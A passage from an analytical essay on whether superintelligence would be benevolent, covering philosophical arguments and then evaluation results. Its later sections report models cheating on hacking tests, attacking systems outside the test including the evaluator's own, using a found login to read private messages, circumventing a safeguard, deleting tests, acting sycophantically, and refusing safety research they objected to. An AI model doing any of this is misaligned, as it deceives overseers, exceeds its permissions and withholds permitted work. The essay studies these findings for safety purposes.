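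Such a gap might not make the machine any less powerful. It could still predict which acts people would call cruel, how angry they would be, and what excuses they would accept. In the argument from moral truth, "knowing" what is right can mean either answering moral questions correctly or sincerely judging that something is right. High intelligence gives us reason to expect that a machine will answer correctly, but internalism connects motives only with sincere judgement. The argument therefore works only if nothing could answer correctly without also judging sincerely, and the professor seems to do so.

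Many internalists hold a weaker view that makes the argument even harder to make. According to conditional internalism, a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or motive to do it if she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed man may believe he ought to ring his daughter but feel no inclination to do it. Conditional internalists can accept that his judgment is sincere, because depression prevents him from meeting the condition.

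A superintelligence might not meet the condition either. Few people would expect it to be psychologically normal by human standards. Whether it would be practically rational depends on what practical rationality involves. A paperclip maximiser is rational if rationality is skill at reaching goals. If rationality includes responding to moral reasons, critics of the orthogonality thesis can't assume that a superintelligence would be rational, because they are trying to prove that it would respond to those reasons.

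Many internalists also accept that a moral motive can lose to a stronger one. A tired commuter may think she ought to give up her seat to an old man, feel a slight pull to stand, and stay where she is. Similarly, a machine might have a faint motive to spare humans and a very strong one to make paperclips. The argument would have to show that the moral motive usually wins in order to be reassuring.

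### Learning about people

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, looks to how minds develop for evidence that general learning and ethical learning depend on each other. He thinks that to respond to what matters ethically, a machine would need to work out what others want and give their wishes weight for their own sake when deciding what to do, but it wouldn't need feelings.

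Much of his evidence comes from small children. An infant depends on other people for almost everything, so she can't predict her world without predicting them. By nine months, infants can tell from someone's behaviour what that person is trying to do. In their second year, they try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, with no encouragement or promise of reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist a rule from an adult in authority if they think it harmful or unfair. Railton adds that a child has to begin by trusting people. If she relied on no one until she had proof that they were reliable, she would never have the experiences that could provide it.

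Railton finds signs of the same social learning in adults. For years, he has asked his ethics students about imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one case, you could stop the trolley by beckoning to a large man, who would step onto the track and be killed. Between 60% and 70% of the students say you shouldn't. In another, you could wave the five workers out of the way, but another man would see you waving, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. Either gesture kills one person and saves five, but most students say they would trust a roommate less for having beckoned and not for having waved. Railton thinks they judge the act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it, which draws on the abilities they use to predict people in daily life.

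These classroom polls are informal, as Railton says, and they concern how people judge, not how they act. In a reply to Railton's earlier work, Greene (2017) argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided moral intuitions. Railton notes that infants come to prefer what is familiar and, a little later, people they see as members of their own group. A machine that learned about ethics as children do might pick up the same prejudices.

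Railton's most direct evidence that the two abilities depend on each other comes from psychopathy. In the research he cites, psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, and they find it hard to stick to long-term plans. This suggests that people who fail to develop ethically often have trouble with other kinds of thinking too. But two things can fail together without either depending on the other, as when a power cut stops both the fridge and the lights. Psychopathy might affect brain systems that humans use for both abilities but that a machine would not need to use for both.

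People with "Machiavellian" personalities are a harder case for Railton. He accepts that they can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others. But he replies that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building one. Self-driving cars that share their data, for instance, will learn to drive safely sooner than cars that use it to gain an advantage over one another.

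This is a good reason to expect intelligent systems to cooperate, but not necessarily with us. A million copies of a paperclip maximiser could share everything they learned, because they would all have the same goal. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". That depends on how much people could still contribute, and a machine better than us at everything might not need our help for long.

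Dung answers Railton mainly by distinguishing moral ability from moral motivation, but he also considers why machines might not revise their goals as people do. He suggests that a machine's final goal could resemble a basic biological drive such as hunger, which people don't reason their way out of. The comparison is only partly convincing. A hunger striker still feels hungry but refuses to eat because something else matters more to her, and other people's safety depends more on what she does than on which drives she has. Dung's better suggestion is that training may give an AI system its goals through a process that doesn't depend on the system's own reasoning, so people might be able to reason their way to better goals even if machines can't. He bases this mainly on reinforcement learning, and says that the final goal of a system trained in other ways is harder to identify.

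### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen thinks that a machine might reach ethics by trying to work out what its own goal is. He begins with the premise, which Bostrom accepts, that programmers can't write out a complex goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. A superintelligence would have to learn these details for itself.

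This leads to what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". Any standard a machine used to judge its final goal would look like its real final goal, but without a standard it couldn't learn anything. Yet people do seem to learn what to want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think he has improved, not just changed. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. An agent adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, and any of them can be revised.

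Goals also have to fit together over time. Petersen borrows a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

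It is hard to say what counts as a program's future self, because a program can copy itself, split in two or design a successor. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would not sharply distinguish between achieving its goal later and having a descendant achieve it. The system and its descendant would belong to the same "teleological thread", Bostrom's term for a series of agents or processes that share a purpose.

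Petersen then applies the argument to the machine's designers, who passed their goals on to it just as it passes its goals on to its successors. To find out exactly what its goal is, the machine should therefore consider what they wanted, and it will realise that they wanted paperclips people could use. Even if one of the designers is a mad scientist who wants revenge on her former boss at an office supply store, her goals are connected to other people's, again with no sharp line between them. The machine ends up looking for a goal that makes the best sense of what everyone wants, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly "just is ethical reasoning".

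The step backwards is the weakest. Parents who want their children to keep their values don't contradict themselves by rejecting their own parents' values. Hortense has a problem because she knows that her Tuesday self will resist her plans, but a machine that could easily overpower people would have no such problem if it ignored them. Two things also aren't alike just because there is no sharp line between them. No exact moment separates day from night, but noon is different from midnight. And a machine whose goals conflicted with ours could restore coherence by dropping ours.

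Today's models acquire whatever goals they have during training, which fits the start of Petersen's argument well. But he also says that learning final goals is "tantamount to reasoning about final goals". Training, however, might adjust a system until it behaves as its developers want without the system ever considering whether its goals make sense.

Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify exactly. If programmers could define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and a superintelligence could develop around the goal of making as many as possible, he thinks we would be "in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He doesn't calculate this figure, but a series of plausible claims could lead to it. He lists five that he thinks Bostrom should accept and adds one of his own. If each had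 an 82% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still lists how any system could learn its final values as a problem for AI safety.

### What each side has to show

Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent has to show that a system can't become skilled at science, strategy and persuasion without also coming to care about people. It isn't enough to show that it would know right from wrong, or that philosophers should withhold the term "moral judgement" from a machine that doesn't care. Railton's theory is the most promising attempt to connect abilities with motives, because it concerns how abilities develop, and researchers could test it. For example, they could train a system to disregard people's interests and see whether it got worse at physics.

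To show that a superintelligence could be bad, it is enough to show that something could have every ability a superintelligence needs and still be an amoralist. Showing that a bad superintelligence is likely is harder, because it requires evidence about the motives that training produces, which neither Hume's theory nor Dung's reply can provide.

Both sides can agree that a machine whose final goal is to do what is right would act on the moral truths it discovered. This holds even on Hume's theory, because the machine would already have the desire it needs to act on them. Its developers would still have to give it that desire, and they might not like what it discovered. Dung notes that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and says that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

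## Are understanding and care part of intelligence?

The ethics professor who cheats her tenants can answer any question about honesty, and a paperclip maximiser could probably give better answers. Bostrom's definition counts that ability as intelligence, whatever the motives behind it. But some philosophers, scientists and theologians think a system that only achieves goals lacks part of intelligence, because it doesn't understand what it is dealing with or because nothing matters to it. If they are right, a merely clever machine could not be a superintelligence, however many problems it solved, though the missing part might make little difference to what it did.

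### Reckoning and judgement

In a 1979 paper on language, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". To follow a story about a man who disgraces himself at a wedding, a reader needs some idea of what it is to have a reputation and lose it. Haugeland thought that only a being that cared about its own life could understand such a story, and that computers had no life to care about.

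Forty years later, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (2019), in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar complaint about newer systems: they can learn and beat people at sophisticated games, but they lack judgement. He contrasts judgement with "reckoning", the kind of calculation computers excel at. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of his book on the subject, explains why machine learning still counts as reckoning. A program can learn from millions of cat photos to recognise new ones, but the result means nothing to the program, which has nothing to lose if it is wrong.

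In the University of Toronto's summary of Smith's account, judgement is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. It also requires a thinker to accept that the world can show her description of it to be wrong. Suppose a hospital's records list a patient as fit to go home, but he can't stand up. A program that relied only on the record would discharge him. A nurse who sees that he can't stand concludes that the record is wrong, because she treats it as a claim about him.

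drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) recalls an idea from Smith's earlier work, that representation happens in a "middle distance" between direct causal contact and total irrelevance. A thermostat is in direct contact with the temperature it responds to. The nurse can think about how her patient will manage his stairs tonight, although she can't see them. Nothing forces a thought like this to be right, so she has to take care that it is.

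Smith's account suggests that a system that can only reckon will fail when the world stops fitting its categories, and may not notice. But a machine doesn't need ethical commitment to check its categories. A paperclip maximiser that mistook hairpins for paperclips would end up with fewer paperclips, so it has good reason to test its beliefs against the facts, and in a sense it does give a damn, though about the wrong thing. Concern for the truth and concern for other people are different, and Smith's "judgement" includes both. In a review quoted by the blog enowning (2020), Maya Krishnan similarly notes that Smith, like Haugeland, draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger but adds ethical content whose origin in Heidegger's texts isn't obvious.

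Smith could answer that the maximiser only calculates as if it cared about paperclips. Its lack of real care would then make no difference to what it does. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on his theory, Smith calls reckoning one of two kinds of intelligence, so he can accept that a machine with a great deal of reckoning alone might be dangerous.

### The Vatican's objection

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025) argues that the word "intelligence" means different things when applied to humans and to AI. It criticises AI researchers for defining intelligence by what a system does. In the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's, regardless of how the machine produces it.

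The note draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who described two ways human intelligence works. Reason (*ratio*) moves step by step towards a conclusion, while intellect (*intellectus*) grasps a truth directly. Someone checking a proof line by line uses reason, and she uses intellect when she suddenly sees why the theorem must be true. The Vatican says human intelligence also involves the body, relationships, and a love of what is true and good. A friend who knows the right thing to say shows intelligence, and people can learn from an illness or a sunset in ways that no device working only with data can match. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but can't think, feel empathy or bear moral responsibility.

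Much of this depends on Christian beliefs about the soul, which won't persuade everyone. Many people without those beliefs would agree that lived experience is valuable to human understanding, but a machine might reach some of the same understanding by another route, or become powerful without it. The Vatican warns that people may lose control of AI models as the models get better at learning independently, and it doesn't claim that machines without real intelligence will be weak. The note also says that humans have their kind of intelligence whether they use it well or badly, so even intelligence in this full sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

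Another reason the Vatican rejects the functional definition is that people who equate human intelligence with the ability to perform tasks may start to value one another by the work they can do. In the Vatican's view, an unconscious patient keeps his full dignity even though he can do no work. This concern is separate from predicting how a machine might behave, so a reader could share it and still use Bostrom's definition for that purpose.

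### How far an agent's care reaches

Smith and the Vatican both think that today's machines don't care about anything. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, define care so broadly that even a bacterium has some. For them, "stress" is the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be for an agent, care is concern to close that gap, and intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and find ways to relieve it. None of these definitions requires feelings, so a bacterium that is short of sugar is under stress. Doctor and colleagues see something similar in machine learning, where a program adjusts itself to reduce its errors or increase its reward.

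They compare agents by the biggest goals that each can pursue, and draw these as a "cognitive light cone". The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it, or that it could affect, without a signal travelling faster than light. The diagram plots space horizontally and time vertically, with the agent in the middle at the present moment. A boundary encloses everything the agent can care about enough to try to change. The boundary is tiny for a bacterium, which deals only with the sugar around it and has little memory or foresight. A dog's is larger, but a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months' time. A human's can extend beyond her death, as when someone saves money for great-grandchildren she will never meet.

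A second cone shows what the agent can physically bring about, which may differ from what it cares about. A chess player who has lost both rooks may still want a checkmate that she can't reach without them. She may also be able to reach a winning position thirty moves away but not care about it, because she can't see that far ahead.

Doctor and colleagues think that care and intelligence drive each other. An agent that responds to other beings' stress as well as its own has more problems to solve and must become more intelligent to solve them. Their model is living tissue, where channels called gap junctions connect neighbouring cells. When one cell is injured, the chemical signal passes into the others, which can't distinguish it from a signal of their own. The cells cooperate because harming a neighbour would harm them too within seconds. Each is still selfish, but its self now includes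 its neighbours. Together they can also pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as making a hand with the right number of fingers.

The extreme case is the Bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to attain complete knowledge for the sake of all living beings. This makes a Bodhisattva's care infinite in space and time, and Doctor and colleagues propose the vow as a design principle for AI.

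However, the diagram shows how far an agent's goals extend, but not whether the agent cares well or whether anyone else would welcome its goals. A paperclip maximiser that planned to turn every galaxy into paperclips would have an enormous light cone, while a nurse devoted to the twelve patients on her ward might have a small one.

Doctor and colleagues consider two villains with goals on this scale. The first vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. They argue that his goals are narrower than they look, because one person's desires are limited and fairly predictable, while a Bodhisattva has to learn the different needs of infinitely many beings. The second villain is Māra, a Buddhist devil who wants nothing for himself and aims only to stop every being from awakening. They grant that his light cone seems to surpass those of selfish agents, but argue that he only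 wants to keep things as they are, which takes far less measuring and changing than a Bodhisattva's work.

Keeping things as they are can be harder than this argument assumes. A prison governor who wants nobody to escape has to know as much about tunnels, forged passes and corrupt guards as the prisoners do, and watch all the prisoners at once. Māra would have to understand every being well enough to defeat all its attempts to awaken. Helping everybody may be harder than thwarting everybody, but both would take vast intelligence, so we can't conclude from this argument that a vast intelligence would be kind.

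The diagram also makes it easy to confuse ambition with ability. Taking the Bodhisattva vow makes a person's light cone infinite, but it doesn't immediately make her cleverer. Doctor and colleagues accept that her mind will mostly work as it did before, but they expect the vow to start a process that makes her more intelligent over time. That is plausible for people, who often learn a great deal for the sake of those they love. The paper reports no experiments showing that widening an AI system's goals would make it more capable.

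Caring well also takes skill. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science describes "the intelligence of care" as an undervalued kind of intelligence. Parents and other caregivers pass on the discoveries and values of earlier generations, but they also protect children while the children experiment and invent their own goals. A good caregiver has to work out what a child is thinking and help her succeed at something the caregiver didn't choose. But a machine could have this skill without the motive to care, since anyone who knows how to nurture a child's independence also knows how to undermine it.

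### Feeling other people's pain

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that fully understanding other minds would also give a mind the motive to care about them. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) contrasts two possible successors to humanity, digital machines that feel nothing and our descendants with genetically enhanced brains. He expects only the descendants to achieve what he calls "full-spectrum superintelligence". In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) explains that such a mind would master both the formal and the subjective properties of minds. He sums this up as "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who tried many psychoactive drugs on himself.

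Pearce thinks an ordinary computer can only ever have Turing's half. He conjectures that unified conscious minds depend on quantum physics, which would mean no conventional program could have one. He argues that a program that feels nothing can't know what pain is, and that calling it generally intelligent would be like calling a person generally intelligent who could never grasp basic arithmetic. Pearce (2016) lists six facets of full-spectrum superintelligence and says that growing computing power will clearly accelerate only one of them, the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure.

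Pearce (2019) argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that sociopaths don't show knowledge and kindness to be separate, because sociopaths don't know enough. They know that somebody is in pain but can't represent what the pain is like from within. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia come closer, because they feel a touch on their own bodies when they watch it happen to someone else. A superintelligence with a much more powerful version of this ability would feel your pain as its own, so it would no more hurt you wantonly than you would hold your own hand in a fire. Pearce thinks that ordinary people partly share the sociopath's limitation, because evolution favoured creatures that behaved as if the world revolved around them, and he therefore regards selfishness as partly a factual mistake.

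A superintelligence of this kind might still not be good for present-day humans. It would care about every being that can feel, including pigs in factory farms, and Pearce doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to keep living as they do now. It might rebuild each of us as a "blissful smart angel", which many people would not choose.

A being can model pain without minding it. A doctor, for example, can predict exactly how much an operation will hurt without feeling any of the pain. Pearce would agree, but would say that the doctor's model leaves out what the pain feels like. However, a being that felt everyone's pain would mainly have a reason to make the feeling stop. It could do so by helping people, by painlessly killing them, or by switching off its own sensitivity, as some nurses and aid workers grow numb to protect themselves. So Pearce's argument needs another premise to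 connect shared pain with concern for other people's good. A commenter on his essay suggests that a rational being that saw through the illusion of separate selves would aim for the well-being of all. Like Kant's and Gewirth's claims, this is a claim about what reason requires, and it needs a similar defence.

Another commenter objects that humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and other people. A machine that used separate systems for the two might predict a person's pain perfectly and feel nothing. Pearce's defender replies that such a "zombie" could take over the world but would not be a full-spectrum intelligence, because it could never explore conscious experience for itself. This reply preserves Pearce's definition but gives up most of the reassurance, because even if a full-spectrum superintelligence would be benevolent, developers might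 build the zombie first.

### Would a superintelligence misread a plain request?

One can avoid these puzzles about consciousness by claiming only that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people were asking it to do. Loosemore (2014) uses this claim in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* to argue against several well-known disaster stories. In one, programmers tell a superintelligence to make humans happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip or rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In another, which comes from Yudkowsky, programmers train an AI to treat smiling faces as a sign of success, and it fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

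The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the AI in Yudkowsky's story is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore agrees, and adds that a superintelligence would know its own reasoning could go wrong, because its concepts would be imprecise, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would sometimes have to cut a search short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine drip was a terrible mistake, it should suspect that its reasoning had failed. The stories work only if the machine never doubts its conclusions, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks a machine built on this doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

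In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes the future its user specifies more likely. As a safeguard, the pump avoids any future in which the user presses a button to show regret. The user starts to reach for the button, but a flaming beam falls and kills him. By the pump's settings, this is an excellent result because he never pressed the button.

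Loosemore could say that the pump isn't intelligent because it understands nothing. But people who take the disaster stories seriously have a reply that applies even to a machine with perfect understanding. A superintelligence whose goal was to maximise smiling faces could know that its programmers had wanted happy people. It could predict their horror and explain their mistake to them. It would still have no reason to change course, because it would be achieving its goal.

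Loosemore's point about fallibility doesn't answer this. The programmers' protests are evidence that they gave the machine the wrong goal, but not that it has misjudged how to reach the goal it has. Likewise, if a chess program's opponent begs it to stop, that isn't evidence that its winning move is a mistake.

In the traditional picture, telling the machine to do what people mean doesn't easily avoid the problem. Programmers have to write that instruction without a superintelligence's help, into an early version of the machine that is too simple to understand it. By the time the machine is clever enough to know what they meant, it already has a goal, and that goal determines how it uses the knowledge.

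Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagree about a possible safeguard, code that makes the machine compare its goal with its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky likes the idea but warns that a machine designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because the machine was supposed to consult the programmers before it did anything. The two men have different designs in mind. Rewiring the programmers could achieve the goal of satisfying them, but it would break a rule that the machine must get permission before acting. The rule looks safer, but somebody still has to make sure the machine follows it and doesn't look for ways around it.

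The behavior of language models has since settled part of this dispute. When asked whether someone who wanted everyone to be happy would be pleased with compulsory dopamine drips, current models answer no and explain why. Loosemore expected systems in which many weak constraints interact, and no single line of code holds the goal, to take context into account better than rigidly logical ones. Today's models are neural networks and don't follow his exact design, but they are closer to his description than to a literal-minded genie.

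Language models have changed the order in which a machine acquires understanding and goals. A model first learns from human writing what people usually mean, and developers then use post-training to shape how it behaves. They no longer have to give a goal to a machine that is too simple to understand it.

Commentators disagree about how much this proves. Some say that language models not only understand instructions but carry them out as people intended, so there is much less reason to fear a machine that understands us but doesn't care. Others answer that they always expected a powerful AI to understand people, and that the hard part was getting it to care. A model that routinely acts on what people mean does provide some evidence about its motives. But post-training often rewards answers that please a rater or pass a test, so a model might learn to aim at the approval or the score. Its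 behaviour would look the same as long as these matched what people wanted.

Chang's coding agent may have misunderstood its user when it deleted the tests. But if it knew that the user wanted to keep them, understanding the request better would not have prevented the deletion.

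## Do more capable models behave better?

If Chang's coding agent deleted the tests because it misunderstood its user, more capable agents should make this sort of mistake less often. If it didn't care what the user wanted, more capable agents might delete tests just as often and hide it better.

Researchers have tested enough models to compare conduct with ability, and the results depend on what they measure. A model might answer moral questions well, behave well in ordinary use, or behave well when a task rewards misconduct, and doing one doesn't guarantee doing another. Similarly, a bank clerk may know that stealing is wrong and be honest with customers all year, then take the money when somebody leaves the vault open.

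### Moral knowledge rose while conduct did not

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety tests measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one, which is what the title refers to. Ren and colleagues gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests.

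The table shows some of their results for models fine-tuned for chat, as correlations in percent. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
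| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS was therefore almost another test of general ability. But the more capable models were also more sycophantic, perhaps because it takes some ability to work out what a user wants to hear. They also did slightly worse on MACHIAVELLI, although scores on that test varied little between models.

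Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave. They warn against using this distinction to predict the results of a new test. The models are also more than two years old, and developers have since worked on sycophancy. But within one group of models, moral knowledge rose with capability while conduct stayed flat or got worse, so a good score on a test of moral knowledge is weak evidence of good conduct.

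They also measured calibration, which is one part of metacognition. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The more accurate models were about as well calibrated as the others, and models fine-tuned for chat were on average worse calibrated than models without that training. Developers have good reason to want well-calibrated models, but in 2024 calibration did not automatically improve with ability.

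### Agreement with human choices

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compares models' moral choices with people's. Takemoto used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. The cases vary by nine factors, including the people's ages, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally. For each model, Takemoto measured how much each factor influenced its choices, then calculated how far these nine numbers were from the human averages.

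He tested 75 versions of models, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Larger models were closer to people, and the distance D shrank with size S according to

D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, since 10<sup>−0.10</sup> is about 0.79. A model has to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for half the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than same-sized models that don't, especially among the smaller ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) had earlier found a similar trend in fewer models.

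A model can get closer to the average person without getting better. Two of the nine factors are social status and physical fitness, so a model gets closer to the average by copying any preference people have for the rich or the slim. The test also covers only choices in imaginary cases, so it is another measure of how models answer moral questions.

### Is capability or training responsible?

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to "deliberate and resource-intensive safety engineering" and say that a highly capable model without such training does not agree as closely. If they are right, the trend could disappear as soon as a developer cut its spending on safety.

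Takemoto's results can't settle this, because he mostly used models fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. Models without that training often give unreliable answers to his questions. He checked whether newer models were closer to people than older ones of the same size, as one would expect if better training methods were responsible, and found that they weren't. But 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for methods to improve. Developers may also put more safety work into their largest models in any given year, in which case he would have attributed the effect of that work to size.

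Ren and colleagues provide better evidence, because they also tested 27 base models, which have had no post-training. The results were generally similar for these models. Safety training therefore probably doesn't explain why more capable models know more about everyday ethics. A simpler explanation is that human writing is full of moral judgements and that larger models learn more from it. Sycophancy also rose with capability among the base models, so post-training was not its only cause.

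Myers and Everett's explanation is more convincing for conduct. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, can lead it to give harmful answers about subjects that weren't in the examples. This happens often enough that researchers have named it emergent misalignment. It would be hard to explain if capability alone made models behave well.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may answer one question very badly and another normally. They tried several training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without behaving badly elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They also recorded the models' internal activity on the test questions before the harmful training. This activity helped predict which questions the models would later answer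 badly, so part of the pattern was present before that training.

Fine-tuning uses very little data compared with a model's initial training, so it presumably leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. If so, a model can keep its skills while its values get worse, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. The effect also suggests that a model's traits are connected. Humility, patience and concern for others may strengthen one another in systems that learn from human writing, but if they do, bad traits can probably spread the same way.

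### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

A paperclip maximiser would go wrong in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether real models fail like this or just make a mess. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

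Suppose a clock is always ten minutes fast. Its squared error is 100, all of which is bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another clock is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half. Its squared error is also 100, but its average error is zero, so the squared error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. The paperclip maximiser is like the clock that is always fast.

Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, and the Qwen3 family. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different answer to one question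 about disconnection nearly every time.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but the larger models tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

A model can become more accurate while becoming less coherent. If its squared bias falls from 75 to 10 and its variance from 25 to 15, its total error drops from 100 to 25, but its incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, rises from 0.25 to 0.6. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained models of different sizes on an artificial problem that required many steps towards a fixed goal. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

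Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is only partly reassuring, since industrial accidents can kill people. Averaging many answers to the same question reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

Their tests also had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, most of the remaining error will be consistent as models improve, just as a student who works harder from the wrong syllabus gets more reliable at answering the wrong questions.

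### Conduct in ordinary use

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, OpenAI says that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give to Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often each model seriously misbehaved. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 cases for Astra, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol, or about one in 740.

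In one case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard. In another, it used a login it had found to read private messages. Astra was also more likely than Sol to look for passwords and other credentials, although it misbehaved less overall. In a separate overview, OpenAI reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised payments or get around controls when using a browser or an office computer.

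These results suggest that a more capable model can also be better behaved in everyday work, but they don't show that greater capability caused the better behavior. OpenAI also changed Astra's initial training data and how it graded the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The company ran the tests itself and acknowledges that a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested.

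The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for a more serious kind of misconduct, the sabotage of safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research, partly because they objected to its direction or to taking part in their own training. Open refusal is much safer than secret sabotage, but it can still delay safety research.

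### When cheating helps

Most everyday tasks give a model little reason to misbehave, because honest methods work. This is less true of tests of hacking ability, in which AISI hides a string of characters in a simulated computer system and tells a model to break in and find it while following certain rules. A model that can't do this honestly can still succeed by breaking the rules.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that were not part of the test. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records and treats the results as minimum figures because this monitor may have missed some cases. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less than others, and concluded that how much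 a model cheats depends largely on the details of its training, not just its ability.

A configuration mistake made one model's task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. When AISI asked models afterwards about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

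AISI points out that the damage from cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a more capable model can find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. A model that cheats in 10% of its tasks is far more dangerous if it can break into a company's systems than if it can only copy answers from the internet.

Later in July, AISI had its own incident during a hacking test in which agents had live internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took actions outside the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. According to AISI, nine of these were among Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

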